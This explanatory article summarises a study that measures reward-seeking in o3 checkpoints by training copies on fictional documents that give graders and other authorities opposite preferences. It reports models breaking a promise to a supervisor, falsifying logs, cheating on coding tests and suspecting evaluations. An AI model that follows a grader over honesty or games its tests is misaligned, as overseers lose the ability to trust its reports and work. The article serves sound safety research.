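A model can write about graders without acting on what it writes, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

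A reward-seeking model need not reward hack, because it will do honest work if that is what the grader rewards. A model can also reward hack without seeking reward, since it can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, with no representation of the grader.

The simplest experiment would describe the grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, includes an example prompt that asks for a random odd number but contains a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as one and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

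The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and training manuals, about who prefers which style of Python code. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader rewards double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and another was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no examples of such behaviour to imitate.

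The measure is how much more often the first copy uses double quotation marks than the second. If the first uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores graders and follows its developers should have a negative gap, since it would use double quotation marks more often when the leadership prefers them.

An earlier version of the method failed because it changed the model's beliefs about only one authority's preferences. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. This left unclear whether the model was trying to satisfy the law or the leadership. Giving the grader and another authority opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

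Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. For each of three choices of coding style, they set every pair of four authorities against each other: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each conflict had two opposite versions, so they trained 36 copies of every checkpoint.

On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever of the other three authorities opposed the grader. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little, whereas a growing tendency to believe or obey documents in general would have affected them too. However, the increase in the grader's favour was much clearer on some tests than on others, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

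### Breaking a promise to complete a task

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish a coding task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

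| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions. When the grader rewarded honesty, the model usually kept its promise, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task completed. Neither a fixed preference for honesty nor one for finishing tasks could explain both results. The pattern was the same in Log Falsification, where the gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

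The late checkpoint had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before reading these documents, so that figure is not evidence that they made the model dishonest. The other set of documents had a large effect, making the model much more honest. This is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the dishonesty could be changed, but the honesty depended on what the model believed about the grader.

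### Checks and limits of the method

To test whether the gap measures what they intended, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please. On the three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader, but the result shows that the measure can mislead.

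They also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. Redwood had independently judged that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents mentioned none of the tricks the models had learned, so reward hacking seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general.

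The method has several other weaknesses. The researchers had to revise the documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could just mean the method had failed. Training on the documents might also change the model in unintended ways. Most of the tasks were short, and all the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family.

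A gap can also arise without the model deliberately choosing the grader over the developer. In one published transcript, the model remembers that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership prefers double ones, so it may have followed the only preference it recalled. But in the transcript about the broken promise, it recalls both preferences and still follows the grader.

### Objections to the interpretation

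Critics of the work on metagaming object that the concept depends on what counts as part of a task's scenario, which the model cannot always know. Any capable model will consider where its prompt came from, and a prompt from an artificial test often looks artificial. In one published example, the model has to say whether a question is part of how developers oversee it. It could hardly answer without thinking about oversight, so this transcript is poor evidence of an unusual interest in graders.

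The objection is weaker when the task never mentions oversight but the model still speculates about hidden evaluations. It also does not explain why the rate rose during training, since the tests stayed the same. But it is a good reason to treat individual transcripts with caution, especially because Højmark and colleagues say they selected theirs to illustrate the behaviour.

Another objection is that the written reasoning may not cause the action. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that they cannot read the reason for o3's misaligned actions directly from its chain of thought. They also tried to push the model's internal activity towards "evaluation" or "deployment". The results were mixed, and on some tests a push in either direction removed misaligned actions, so the distinction between a test and real use does not seem to have controlled the model's behaviour.

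o3 can also take actions aimed at the grader without writing about the grader. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of responses but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of responses contained such an action without written reasoning about the grader. Counting statements about graders can therefore underestimate reward-seeking as well as overestimate it.

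A model can also earn high reward without representing reward. It could memorise a good action for every training task or, more realistically, learn separate habits that each happened to score well. The experiment with opposite beliefs is the best evidence against this explanation of the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour, because fixed habits would not change when the model learned something new about a grader. Kimi K2.5 fits this explanation better, since it learned to cheat on tests but became only slightly more responsive to what graders reward.

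Everyday experience also counts against a general drive for reward. Many users find that recent models do ordinary programming work without looking for a grader to satisfy, although others report frequent cheating on long, difficult tasks. Højmark and colleagues expect a model to seek reward more on tasks that resemble its training, and they do not claim that reward-seeking is a fixed trait. Results on coding tests are therefore an unreliable guide to how a model behaves in conversation.

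### Whether a base model would suspect a test

Training only on prediction also favours considering whether a text comes from a test. Exam questions, benchmark problems and ordinary requests continue in different ways, so recognising the source lowers log loss. If the layout of a number problem reveals whether the next number is 16 or 14, as in the earlier example, using this clue cuts the loss on that number from 0.97 bits to zero.

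The two objectives encourage a model to give the hypothesis different weights. Suppose 5% of texts that begin like a certain request come from tests. A calibrated predictor gives that possibility a weight of 5% and would lose accuracy if it treated every such text as a test. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores every response. A model that always assumes a grader is present is therefore right throughout this training, and nothing corrects the assumption until people start using the model.

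The two kinds of model would also use the hypothesis differently. A predictor that recognises a test will continue the text in the usual way for such texts, including mistakes if test-takers often made them. A model trained on reward can earn more of it by working out which response will score best. A base model might still write that it suspects a test, because its training data may contain discussions of AI evaluations and transcripts in which other models write the same thing.

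The o3 results fit this division but are only indirect evidence for it. If o3's ability to recognise tests hardly changed while it mentioned them much more often, much of that ability probably came from earlier training. Training on prediction is the obvious source, but the early checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, so its 2% rate can't be treated as a base model's rate.

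The experiment with opposite beliefs separates knowing about a grader from acting on that knowledge. Both the early and the late checkpoints learned the fictional preferences through next-token prediction on the same kinds of document, but the preferences affected their behaviour to different degrees. Running the same experiment on o3's base model would show how much of their response to the preferences existed before reinforcement learning. The base model would first need some supervised fine-tuning to attempt the tasks, and the example answers would have to avoid mentioning graders.
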